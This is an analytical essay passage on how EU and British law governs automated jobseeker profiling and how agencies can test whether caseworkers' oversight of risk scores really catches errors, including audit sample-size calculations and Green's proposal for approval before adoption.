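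Britain and the EU differ more in the consequences of failing the test than in the test itself. In Britain, an organisation may generally make significant, solely automated decisions if it tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive information, as a jobseeker score often does. If a score uses no such data, a British agency that admits its caseworkers add nothing must provide those safeguards, while an EU agency that admits this needs a specific law allowing the practice or has to stop. The EU agency therefore has more reason to insist that its caseworkers are really deciding.

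### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead imposes duties on high-risk systems whether a person or a computer makes the final decision. *When Is a Decision Automated* argues that legal definitions of automated decisions fit poorly with systems that assist people rather than replace them. It proposes supplementing the GDPR and the AI Act with a classification of automated decision-making that helps identify which fundamental rights are at stake. The AI Act does cover many systems that assist people, but only if they count as "AI" and are high-risk.

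Jobseeker profiling is probably high-risk in most cases. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. The preamble mentions social services that protect people who have lost their jobs. Sweden's tool, which assesses who is suited to a coaching programme, seems to fit. A forecast like Fribourg's, which caseworkers only see before they plan their meetings, is harder to classify because it does not determine anyone's eligibility. An agency could also argue that a particular course is useful but not essential.

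The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. So if the use is on the list, an agency can't avoid the duties by calling its score a second opinion.

Whether a given score comes from an AI system is less certain. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Poland's questionnaire, which gives fixed points for each answer, and Catalonia's employability number would most likely fall outside the definition. In non-binding guidelines from February 2025, the Commission also excluded some established statistical methods, including certain uses of linear and logistic regression, as too basic. Kopf seems to make a similar distinction, since The International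 quotes him as saying that one would probably use AI today instead of the regression calculations of that time.

If agencies and courts read the definition this narrowly, the Act's oversight duties will not cover some of the systems that most need them. The Polish formula did not estimate anyone's chances of work, and caseworkers almost never corrected it. Its simple arithmetic did not improve their oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

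The high-risk duties for these uses now apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use and do not significantly redesign. An agency that keeps an old model may therefore have longer to comply than one that builds a better model.

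Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must supply suitable people and monitor how it works. An agency that has a model developed and puts it into service under its own name is both, so AMS could not have left the design to the company that built its model. The main duties relate to the four premises like this:

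| Duty | Who has it | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it malfunctions | Provider | 1 and 3 |
| Enable them to stay aware of automation bias | Provider | 2, and perhaps 3 |
| Enable them to interpret the output correctly | Provider | 1 and 3 |
| Enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output | Provider | 2 |
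| Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | 2 and 3 |
| Monitor the system in use, following the provider's instructions | Deployer | Possibly 4 |

This goes well beyond Article 22 of the GDPR. The duty to provide "necessary support" could matter most, because support can include time. A four-minute interview with sixteen questions, as in Poland, would be hard to reconcile with that duty. An agency that reprimands staff for wrongly overriding a score, but never for wrongly accepting one, could also have trouble showing that its staff have the necessary authority.

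The duty on automation bias is less promising, because warier caseworkers may override more scores whether or not the scores are wrong. Warnings don't always increase overrides, either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who were warned about discrimination followed the biased model no less often than others followed the fair one.

It is also unclear whether any of these duties requires evidence that oversight improves decisions. The word "effectively" could be read that way, especially since the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the detailed requirements concern what overseers are able to do. A provider could supply a clear manual, a list of factors and an override button, and the deployer could train its staff, without anyone checking whether the staff override the right cases. Public bodies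 must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it and describe their oversight measures, but this description is again only evidence of how oversight is designed.

The record-keeping rules may not fill the gap. Deployers must normally keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but checking a prediction that someone will be unemployed for a year takes a year. An agency that deletes its logs after six months could comply and still be unable to link its caseworkers' overrides to the outcomes.

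Article 86 closes part of the gap that the GDPR leaves. It gives people affected by a decision the right to have the deployer explain, clearly and meaningfully, an AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer based the decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the decision. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

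A Swedish jobseeker could use this right to ask what part the tool played and what the caseworker added. The agency would have to say, for example, that the tool placed her too close to the labour market and that the caseworker found no reason to depart from its assessment. A letter saying that "we" have assessed her prospects would not be enough. Because the right is tied to high-risk systems, jobseekers probably cannot rely on it before December 2027. It also arises only after the decision, so it helps the jobseeker challenge a score more than it helps the caseworker check one.

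Much will depend on how the Commission and the standards bodies spell out what these general words mean. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines, with practical examples, on which systems are high-risk. These guidelines could settle whether access to a training course counts as an essential service. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are responsible for the technical standards. If a provider follows a standard the EU has officially adopted for this purpose, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The Commission cited the lack of finished standards as one reason for proposing the delay.

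The wording of Article 14 would allow a standard on human oversight to require only documents, such as a training plan and a description of the screen. It would also allow a standard to require evidence that people reject more wrong scores with the screen than without it, and that any increase in the number of correct scores they reject is smaller.

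## How to test whether oversight works

A rule on human oversight could require an agency to show that caseworkers can depart from a risk score, that they do depart from it, or that their departures catch errors and improve decisions. The third standard of proof is the hardest to meet, but an agency can satisfy any of the three in form only.

| What the agency shows | Evidence it needs | How to meet it in form only |
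|---|---|---|
| Oversight is possible | A working override on the screen, written authority to use it, enough time per case | Add a button that supervisors discourage people from using |
| Oversight is exercised | Override rates, time per case, recorded reasons | Set a quota of overrides, or keep files open on the screen for longer |
| Oversight is effective | Hit rates and false alarm rates, and a comparison with following every score | Test caseworkers on errors that anyone would spot |

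The software in Polish job centres let caseworkers change any profile, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Inspecting the screen would not have revealed this, so an inspector learns more by asking a few caseworkers to override a score, timing them, and finding out what happened to the last colleague who overrode one.

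An agency may not know whether its oversight is real. According to *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), a letter from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the country's tax administration reported that it had more than 100 tools for selecting cases for extra attention, with human intervention for over three quarters of them. The authority told the administration to assess whether that intervention was also meaningful.

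Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. EDPS cites an external audit that found police followed VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Police may have deferred to the system, or it may usually have been right. An override quota would make the rate useless, since caseworkers could meet it by overriding scores in cases where doing so makes no difference.

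Time per case is informative about oversight mainly when it is very short, as it was in Poland, because a caseworker who spends half an hour with a jobseeker may still never question the score.

### What regulators recommend

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions that covers all three standards. Some items concern whether oversight is possible, such as whether the override button is easy to reach and whether there is a maximum workload per shift. Others concern how often people override the system, the rate at which they detect errors, and how oversight affects the quality of decisions.

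The checklist sets no target for any of these measures, so an institution whose staff caught one error in twenty could still truthfully tick the box for having defined an error detection rate. EDPS says the checklist is not a formal test of compliance. It would work poorly as one and is more useful as a list of things to measure.

The Dutch data protection authority has written guidance for organisations that want a person's involvement to count under Article 22 of the GDPR. The consultation draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), consists largely of questions, such as how much time people have and whether they suffer for going against the algorithm. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) reports that the final version was published in July 2025 with the same four themes of people, technology and design, process, and governance.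 *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several organisations that commented on the draft asked about its legal status. The draft says that it is not a checklist and that not every question applies everywhere.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to the AI Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Together with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they turned Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14 on human oversight, into guiding questions for companies that build recruitment systems. The questions are meant to help a company collect evidence of compliance while it designs the system. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical evaluation to future work, so nobody yet knows whether companies that use the questions end up with better oversight.

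They also point out that a company that builds its system on somebody else's general-purpose model may not get the technical information it needs to answer the questions, and that the organisation using the system may then struggle to oversee it. An employment service that bought such a system might be unable to tell caseworkers where the model tends to go wrong.

### What case records can show

The easiest way to gather evidence on whether oversight works is to group caseworkers' overrides by what happened to the jobseekers afterwards. This comparison can be badly misleading when the support jobseekers receive changes their outcomes.

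Suppose a tool marks 100 people for independent job search, but their caseworkers send them on a course, and 60 find work within six months. The tool seems to have been right about those 60, so overriding it looks like a mistake in each case. But if only 45 would have found work without the course, the tool was wrong about 55 people, not 40, and 15 sound overrides look like mistakes. A course that kept people too busy to apply for jobs would make some mistaken overrides look sound.

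| Tool recommends | Caseworker chooses | What later employment reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Independent search | Independent search | Whether the person could find work alone |
| A programme | Independent search | Whether the person could find work alone |
| Independent search | A programme | Unclear, because the programme may have changed the outcome |
| A programme | A programme | Unclear, for the same reason |

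An agency can therefore learn much from its records about overrides that keep people out of programmes. Overrides that put people into programmes probably did most of the harm in Sweden, and an agency needs a comparison group to evaluate them. Random assignment can provide one, as it did there.

The agency also has to follow up the cases in which caseworkers agreed with the tool. Data on overrides alone can show only what share of overrides were right. To calculate the hit rate, which is the share of wrong scores that caseworkers overrode, the agency needs to know how many wrong scores they accepted.

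Records are more useful if caseworkers write down their own judgement before they see the score. The agency can then compare the first judgement, the score, the final decision and the outcome. If a caseworker was right at first but changed her judgement to match a wrong score, the score made the decision worse, which an override rate would not show. If she accepts scores only when they match her first judgement, that points to selective adherence.

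Writing down a judgement takes time, and a caseworker in a hurry may enter whatever she expects the software to produce. The Dutch draft suggests asking for a decision before the algorithm gives its output in several cases, which is less work than doing it in every case. It also suggests having people make some decisions without the algorithm, which would show whether they still can.

Recorded reasons help too, but not if caseworkers have to give them only when they override the score, as in Poland. The software could instead pick one case in ten at random, before the caseworker decides, and ask her for a short reason whether she agrees or overrides. Overriding would then take her no more work than agreeing. She could still enter a stock phrase such as "I agree with the assessment" instead of a real reason. An auditor can check for this by looking for a fact about the jobseeker that was not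 already in the file.

EDPS also recommends that more than one person independently review high-impact decisions, and that the organisation record how often they disagree. Disagreements reveal errors before outcomes are known. If each case has one right answer and two caseworkers choose differently in 20% of cases, their average error rate must be at least 10%. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because both may have followed the same wrong score.

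### Feedback, and a study of tutors

The Dutch authority suggests giving people feedback on how accurately they handle an algorithm's results. In a job centre, the feedback could include how many people with a job offer started work.

A small study suggests that a better interface can't make up for missing feedback. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on what the assistant did badly.

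The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from the students and from one another, and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. Faas and colleagues made six changes to the interface, which the tutors used in the final weeks. A filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on made the work more stimulating, and being able to share conversations gave them a sense of community. They still doubted whether their comments had any effect, which was reasonable because the course team used the comments to update the assistant only once.

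Faas and colleagues attribute the tutors' missing sense of impact to the oversight rather than the interface. The study had only eight tutors and did not measure how many errors they caught, so it cannot show that feedback would have made them better at the job. But it gives agencies reason to doubt that a redesigned screen will keep caseworkers attentive for years if nobody ever tells them what happened to their corrections.

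### Test files with known errors

An agency can avoid the problem of unknown outcomes by testing caseworkers on files where it already knows whether the score is wrong. The Dutch draft calls this mystery shopping, in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether people notice.

Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection. As EDPS describes it, the system inserts fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. This keeps people alert when real threats are rare and gives them the feedback that caseworkers lack.

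The method is harder to use in a job centre because caseworkers get much of their information from talking to the jobseeker. A test file would need an actor or a recorded interview to give the caseworker a fair chance of spotting the error. The test must also never use a real jobseeker's score, because someone whose score the agency had falsified could lose a training place if the caseworker missed the error. The EDPS checklist likewise allows planted anomalies only where they do not affect individuals.

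The agency can test caseworkers on invented files with planted errors, or on closed cases whose outcomes it knows, with the names removed. Invented files are good for testing whether caseworkers notice wrong data. Closed cases are better for testing forecasts, provided they come from people who received no programme. However, a caseworker reviewing a closed case can't ask the jobseeker the question that might have exposed an error.

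When an agency tests oversight by planting errors, the hit rate can depend on which kinds of errors it plants. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught most misspelled numbers but missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules. An agency could therefore report an excellent hit rate by planting misspellings. A testing requirement should specify the mix of errors, or at least make the agency report a hit rate for each kind.

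Caseworkers who know about the test may also look harder than usual, especially if half the files are wrong. The test would then measure what they can do with time and attention, which may be better than what they usually do. Mixing a few test files into normal work would give a more realistic result.

### How many test files an audit needs

Suppose caseworkers override 17% of wrong scores and 12% of correct ones, roughly the rates in the earlier example of a thousand scores. How many test files would an audit need to detect that difference? The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and to require an 80% chance (called power) of detecting one that does. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, the number of files of each kind is

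**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)] / (H − F)²**

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. The result is 7.85 × (0.141 + 0.106) / 0.0025, or about 775 wrong files and 775 correct ones.

An agency can manage this. If 100 caseworkers take part, each has to judge about 16 files. The calculation assumes the judgements are independent, so the agency should use many different files. If everyone judged the same 16, one unusually obvious error could change the result.

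The same audit can't be used to assess an individual caseworker, because she would have to judge all 1,550 files herself, more than ten times as many decisions as the average Swedish caseworker made in Rambjer's data. A smaller test of 20 wrong and 20 correct files would be unreliable. In about 41% of such tests, a caseworker with the rates above would override no more wrong files than correct ones, and so would seem unable to recognise errors.

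This is one reason to report results for an agency or a large office rather than for named staff. Another is that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm openly, as the Dutch authority warns. An agency that disciplined caseworkers for their scores on a short test would punish many of them for bad luck and make the rest wary of overriding the algorithm.

Passing the test would show only that caseworkers can recognise some errors. If the score is right 68% of the time, overriding it at these rates would still make decisions worse, as in the earlier example. Suppose more capable caseworkers override 30% of wrong scores and 10% of correct ones. In 100 real cases, they would correct 9.6 decisions and introduce 6.8 errors, a net gain of 2.8 correct decisions. An audit would need about 630 files of each kind to have an 80% chance of confirming that these caseworkers improve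 on the score.

### Testing the explanation itself

None of these tests shows whether an explanation helped. To find out, the agency has to compare caseworkers who see explanations with caseworkers who do not, and it should assign them at random because volunteers may be keener or more sceptical than their colleagues. Randomising whole job centres, as Wan and colleagues did, works poorly when there are only six.

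This comparison needs many more files. Suppose an explanation raises the hit rate from 17% to 22% and leaves the false alarm rate at 12%. The agency has to show that the gap between the two rates grew by 5 points, and each of the four rates adds uncertainty. It would need about 1,645 wrong and 1,645 correct files in each group, or nearly 6,600 judgements in total. Both groups can judge the same files, which saves some work.

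A smaller study could easily miss an explanation's benefit or harm, so a result of "no significant difference" from 200 files would be little evidence either way. EDPS describes one example of harm, a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

An agency could reasonably save money by leaving out the explanations and testing only whether oversight works, but then it couldn't cite its explanations as the reason oversight works.

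### Green's alternative

Most of these tests take place after an agency has begun to use a tool. But Green's proposal would let an agency adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions only after it has justified the tool in writing, shown that the planned oversight works, and obtained public approval.

The agency would first ask whether the algorithm should be used in the decision. Green would ban some uses however accurate the tool is. For other uses, he considers how trustworthy the tool has proved and how much human discretion the decision needs. If the tool is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, people should decide alone. If the tool is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

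Choosing a programme for a jobseeker involves more than a forecast, so it probably requires a fair amount of discretion. If so, an employment service would need evidence that caseworkers decide better with the score than without it, not just evidence that the model is accurate.

Green proposes gathering this evidence in two rounds of experiments. The first would test the tool with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit. The results would help the agency find problems and try remedies. Practitioners would then test the most promising design. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how staff use the tool after its launch. None of the 41 policies Green surveyed required an agency to test people and the algorithm together before adoption.

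The agency would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For larger agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and must respond to them.

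Cost looks like a weak objection to a basic test of whether caseworkers recognise errors. At ten minutes a file, 1,550 judgements take about 260 hours, or less than three hours each for 100 caseworkers. By comparison, Austria's employment service lost about €2.5 million on a system it never put into full use. Testing an explanation would take about 1,100 hours, which a national agency could still afford but which would seriously burden a small municipality. Small agencies that use the same tool could share the work, though Green notes that practitioners' responses depend on how each institution introduces the tool.

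Delay is a more serious objection. The experiments need not take long, because they can use closed cases whose outcomes are already known, but public approval might take longer. In the meantime, caseworkers would keep using their own judgement or an older tool, neither of which has had to pass any test. If the new tool is better, the delay leaves jobseekers worse off. Green replies in part that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms also take time, and his proposal does not require evidence that they work.

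An agency could reduce the delay by introducing the tool in randomly chosen offices first and comparing them with the rest. This is a weaker safeguard than Green's, because some jobseekers would be harmed if the tool worked badly. But it would test the tool under real workloads and supervisors, which laboratory experiments leave out. Green's first round of experiments may also be a poor guide, since members of the public often rely on advice more than experts do in their own work.

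The EDPS recommends reviewing oversight arrangements whenever the system changes. This matters even when the model improves, because overrides that used to help may then do harm. But if every update required new public approval, an agency might keep an inferior model to avoid the approval process. It would be more sensible to repeat the test after each substantial update and seek new approval only if caseworkers fail it or the agency wants to use the score for something else.
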